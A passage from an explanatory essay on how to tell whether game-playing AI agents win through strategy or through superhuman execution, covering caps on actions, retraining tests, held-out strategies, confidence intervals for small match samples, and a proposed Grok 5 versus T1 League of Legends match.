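In separate battles where it controlled every unit individually, the same combination of models won only 7 of 105. Units often kept attacking while their weapons recharged, even when an enemy was close and they could have stepped away. These battles show that a sensible general plan doesn't ensure good unit control, but they don't measure how well the army fought in full games, which used different control code.

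Shen and colleagues gave the model StarCraft's detailed actions instead of scripted ones. In their agent, a planner chooses the next goal, an executor turns it into orders, and verifiers send faulty orders back. The team played 60 games against level 7 with each version.

| Version of the agent | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Planner and verifiers | 55% |
| Verifiers only | 40% |
| Planner only | 37% |
| Neither | 2% |

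Checking commands helped about as much as planning, but the two are not fully separate. A verifier also tests the planner's choices against rules that human experts wrote, so some of the strategy came from those rules.

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve an agent's decisions by letting it predict the next five seconds. Asking their smaller model to reconsider each action raised its share of valid commands from 25% to 78%, but its wins at level 7 rose only from zero to one in 20 games. With a trained predictor, it won four. The predictor forecast the agent's own resources and production well, but its forecasts of enemy unit positions were slightly worse than assuming that nothing would change. The agent fought somewhat more efficiently, but most of its improvement probably came from smoother macro rather than from anticipating the opponent's plan.

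### Cap a finished agent, then retrain it

A more direct test is to remove a strong agent's remaining mechanical advantage. Experimenters would limit its reaction speed, accuracy and rate of useful orders in fights to what professionals achieve, and measure how much weaker it gets. They would then retrain it under those limits to see how much strength it recovers and whether it plays differently.

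With R(a, b) again the rating after training under limits a and playing under limits b, the two measurements are

drop = R(old, old) − R(old, human),

recovery = R(human, human) − R(old, human).

Ratings don't reveal a change of plan, so the experimenters also need to sort games by strategy. If p(σ) is the share of games in which the agent used strategy σ before retraining, and q(σ) the share afterwards, the change in its plans is

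½ Σ |p(σ) − q(σ)|.

An agent that moves from 80% ground armies and 20% aircraft to an even split scores 30%, because that share of its armies switched from ground to air. A different mix isn't necessarily better strategy, so it also helps to count how often the agent responds to a new enemy army it has scouted.

Here are three invented agents, with invented numbers, that each fit one of the three views.

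| Invented agent | Rating under old limits | Capped, not retrained | Retrained under the cap | Change in plans | Answers a new enemy army |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 2,000 | 1,880 | 1,980 | 35% | 50% of the time, then 70% |
| Birch | 2,000 | 1,450 | 1,560 | 30% | 15%, then 15% |
| Cedar | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,900 | 5% | 45%, then 45% |

Ash loses only 120 points, so it wasn't relying heavily on superhuman execution. It then regains 100 of them while responding to its opponents more often, as supporters of the limits would hope.

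The cap lowers Birch's rating by 550 Elo points, which implies it would win about 4% of games against its uncapped version. Retraining changes the armies it builds most often but recovers only a fifth of the loss. Birch still doesn't adapt to what the opponent builds, so the critics would be right about it.

Cedar gets weaker and then partly recovers, but its plans hardly change. This fits the view that Cedar learned its strategy from human games and varied opponents. The experimenters could test this by training another version of Cedar without human games. If the new version followed different plans in 60% of its games, that would mean the human games had shaped Cedar's play far more than the cap did.

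Birch could also have recovered 500 rating points by switching to a unit whose timing the experimenters had forgotten to limit. Its recovery would have looked like Ash's, but it would only have exchanged one mechanical advantage for another. To tell the difference, the experimenters would have to find out what the new plan relied on, limit that as well, and see whether the rating collapsed again.

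Retraining gives an agent extra practice, so the test needs an identical control agent that gets the same amount under the old limits. Each version also needs several training runs, because one run can go badly by chance. A poor recovery might only mean that the learning method works badly under the new limits, as with the Smash agents that couldn't predict ahead. DeepMind's comparison of seven caps didn't measure how much a finished agent's performance dropped or whether its plans changed.

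### Testing what the agent has not practised

An agent could pass the cap test with memorised plans. To check for this, researchers could remove a strategy from training. They might delete every cannon rush from the human replays, stop all league agents from using one, and then have moderately skilled opponents try it against the agent. For comparison, the same opponents would use a familiar rush that works equally well against humans. If the agent beat the familiar rush in 75% of games and the new one in 70%, it would have learned something general about defending. A fall to 30% against the new rush would suggest that it had learned answers to particular openings.

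People who choose new strategies to test an agent may miss the ones it handles worst. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for many different situations in which a trained agent fails. It doesn't require training an opponent first. Researchers could use it to choose starting positions, then check whether a human can bring about the same failures in a normal game.

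Repeated play against one frozen agent tests whether an opponent can learn to beat it. TStarBot-X would allow this test. The opponent could be a program instead of a professional, as in Go. For StarCraft, I would severely limit the opponent's speed, for example to five actions in five seconds. If it still beat the agent most of the time, superior execution couldn't be the reason, and we could see from the replays where the agent's decisions failed. As KataGo's case shows, though, this would not prove that the agent's earlier wins had been mechanical.

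Matches against humans also need a fairer measure of speed than raw APM. Researchers could count only the orders that change what a unit does during a fight, and divide by the time spent fighting. In the earlier example, where 15 of the professional's 25 actions in five seconds were useful, a fair cap would limit the agent to 15 instead of 22. A fair match would also add errors as large as a human's to the agent's aim, since the count doesn't measure precision.

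### How much a few games can show

AlphaStar's 4–1 result against Serral is a win rate of 80%, but five games leave a wide range of possibilities. An exact 95% interval, the kind that Tseng and colleagues use for their Go results, starts at the win rate p for which four or more wins in five would happen only 2.5% of the time:

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.28.

At the upper end, four wins or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time:

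1 − p⁵ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.995.

AlphaStar's true chance of winning a game against Serral could be anywhere from 28% to over 99%. For the BlizzCon streamer who reportedly won 7–3, the range is 35% to 93%. Both ranges include 50%, so neither result shows who was the better player.

The two scores also don't firmly show that the streamer found AlphaStar easier to beat than Serral did. If AlphaStar had been equally likely to beat both players, a gap at least this large in the streamer's favour would still occur about one time in ten. This calculation assumes that a player's chances stay the same from game to game, which is wrong if the player is learning.

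Recent work also uses too few games to measure win rates precisely. JEV-Star won all four of its games, which gives an exact 95% interval of 40% to 100% for its win rate. Kim and colleagues report that their agent won 14 of 20 duels against its strongest rival, with a 90% interval above 50%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 46% to 88%, which includes 50%. Measuring a win rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 100 games, and measuring it to within five takes about 400.

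More games don't help if they involve the wrong opponents. OpenAI Five's 42 losses in 7,257 Arena games give a very narrow interval for its win rate, from 99.2% to 99.6%. But this describes how it did against the teams that happened to turn up. If prepared teams play a share w of the games and win with probability q, and other teams win with probability r, then

total loss rate = wq + (1 − w)r.

Suppose prepared teams had played 15 of the games, or about 0.2%. The total would be 42 wins if they had won all 15 and the other teams had won 27, or if they had lost all 15 and the other teams had won 42. We therefore can't tell from the total whether the prepared teams' win rate, q, was 100% or 0%.

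### Grok 5 against T1

In November 2025, Elon Musk proposed another public match. He said Grok 5, a planned model from his company xAI, could beat the best human team at League of Legends, a five-a-side game much like Dota 2. He named T1, the reigning world champions. According to International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*, Grok would watch a monitor through a camera with no better than 20/20 vision, and would react and click no faster than a professional. These limits are meant to make it rely on strategic understanding, as DeepMind's researchers hoped AlphaStar would.

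T1 replied, "We are ready. Are you?" Its star player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, said in December that he believed the team could win. PC Gamer's *A Grok update was apparently delayed* cites a Business Insider report that xAI had set up a "war room" to teach Grok the game. International Business Times found no confirmed date for the match as of April 2026, and it does not appear to have taken place by early October.

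The camera would remove some of earlier agents' advantages, because Grok would have to read health bars and judge distances from an image instead of getting exact numbers from the game. But the published terms limit how fast it may click but not how accurately. They also don't specify whether "no faster than a professional" means a typical reaction time or the fastest ever recorded, which Grok could then match every time.

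Even with equal eyesight, Grok could attend to more of the screen at once than a person. A person sees sharply only near the point they are looking at, while a camera can record the minimap, every health bar and the fight in the middle of the screen equally well. Grok could also track exactly when each enemy ability would be ready again. The terms don't rule out copies of one model controlling all five players and coordinating without talking, as OpenAI Five's did.

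A single exhibition would be weak evidence whoever won. Even if Grok won a best-of-five series 3–0, the exact 95% confidence interval for its chance of winning a game would run from 29% to 100%. A test would reveal more about Grok's strategy if T1 could practise against a frozen version for several weeks and then play that version again with Grok's clicks made as inaccurate as a professional's.
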